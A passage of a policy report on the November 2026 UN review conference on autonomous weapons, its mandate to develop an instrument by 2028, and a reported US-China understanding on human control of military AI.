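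The General Assembly can adopt a resolution over the objections of a few states, but the CCW does not have to act on it. It is also easier to support negotiations on an "instrument" than a binding treaty, which may explain why 163 states backed the resolution and only about 100 called for a treaty the following month.

Before the review conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch (2026) and Stop Killer Robots asked states for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. The conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Greek outlet Infocom reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and that some formal meetings were cancelled because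 Russia objected to the procedure. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, also describes Russia as dragging out the talks.

Delegates argued over a few words until after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that some delegates would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference settled on "develop". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* quotes him as saying that the work would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which it can regulate.

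The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

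The mandate is an advance on 2021, since the group now has an agreed text to build on and two years to produce an instrument. But the same states keep their vetoes and can still reject a binding protocol in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a clear aim would not settle the remaining disputes. The delay at least leaves time to add a clause on labelling simulated data in exercises, which would be less contentious than a ban.

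### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China have also discussed human control directly, in talks on AI between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved when militaries use AI to make decisions, Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Trump mentioned only a need for "joint guardrails", without details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

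An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, and this one does not define "involved". It could require a person to approve every attack, which the Pentagon's directive does not, or only require a commander to approve a mission in advance.

An earlier step may be more useful if a machine or its crew mistakes a drill for an attack. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Either government could use the channel to explain that an alert came from a test, as the Americans might have done when NORAD's fighters took off in 1979.
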